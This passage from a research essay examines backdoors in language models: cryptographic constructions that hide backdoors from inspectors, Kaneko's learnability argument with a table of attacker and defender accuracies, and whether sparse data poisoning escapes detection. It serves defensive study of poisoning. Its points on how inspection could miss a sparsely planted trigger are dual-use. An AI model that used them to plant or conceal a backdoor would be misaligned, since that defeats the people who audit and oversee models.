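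Another construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that computes randomly chosen features of the input and learns only how to combine them. The company runs the normal training procedure but replaces the random choices with ones that have a secret structure. Distinguishing these from truly random choices would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be too hard for any efficient algorithm. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer, but it assumes that a different problem is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this stronger guarantee for large language models.

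In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the model's code, its weights or the randomness used in training. Someone who only adds documents to the web controls none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because the spectral filters of Tran and colleagues can find it. But those filters aren't guaranteed to work on 250 poisoned documents in a huge corpus, so the remark is less reassuring in that case.

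Kaneko gives a stronger argument about poisoned data. If an attacker trains a model on labeled examples until it can tell triggered inputs from others, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned examples to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

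To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position, and a much harder one combined all 16. The table compares how accurately two copies of Qwen2.5-7B distinguished triggered lists from others, one trained by the attacker and the other by a defender using the same number of labeled examples. Guessing gives 50%.

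| Triggered examples | Attacker, simple rule | Defender, simple rule | Attacker, hard rule | Defender, hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The attacker's model memorized many of its training examples for the hard rule, reaching 85% accuracy on them, but that accuracy didn't carry over to new lists.

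The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which an inspector usually lacks. It also covers only labeled examples drawn from the same kind of input that later activates the backdoor, not documents that state a rule, like those used to create Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. It therefore rules out a cryptographic barrier to learning the trigger rule, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can discover the backdoor.

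### Whether a small dose leaves a fainter trace

Kaneko's experiment varied the dose, but it doesn't show how the dose affects the trace in a model, because the defender never examined the backdoored model. The defender's accuracy rose because it received more labeled examples. Hughes and colleagues trained models with poison shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, mostly 10%. They cite 2025 work by Yan and colleagues showing that detection is highly sensitive to poisoning intensity. None of these tests used poison shares close to the tiny ones in the pretraining experiments.

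Whether more clean data hides a backdoor probably depends on which trace an inspector looks for. In the two-weight regression, clean data almost eliminates the effect on inputs without the trigger but leaves the trigger's weight intact. By analogy, side effects on benchmarks and differences on random text should become much fainter as the amount of clean data grows. A search that tries the trigger should still produce a strong reaction, as long as the backdoor works.

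Sparse poisoning would probably weaken Microsoft's first step most. If a model freely generates documents in the same proportions as its training data, and 250 of the 260 million training documents are poisoned, the chance that at least one of 510 outputs resembles the poison is about 0.05%. The effect on probes is harder to predict, because nobody knows whether a few hundred poisoned documents would make a backdoor as prominent in the model's internal state as heavy fine-tuning did.

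Researchers could use Souly and colleagues' design to test directly whether an inspection depends on the share of poisoned documents in the corpus. They could train models with 250 and 500 poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes, keep the models in which the backdoor works equally well, and run the same inspections on each. If detection rates fell as the corpus grew, the inspection would depend on that share, even though the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents.
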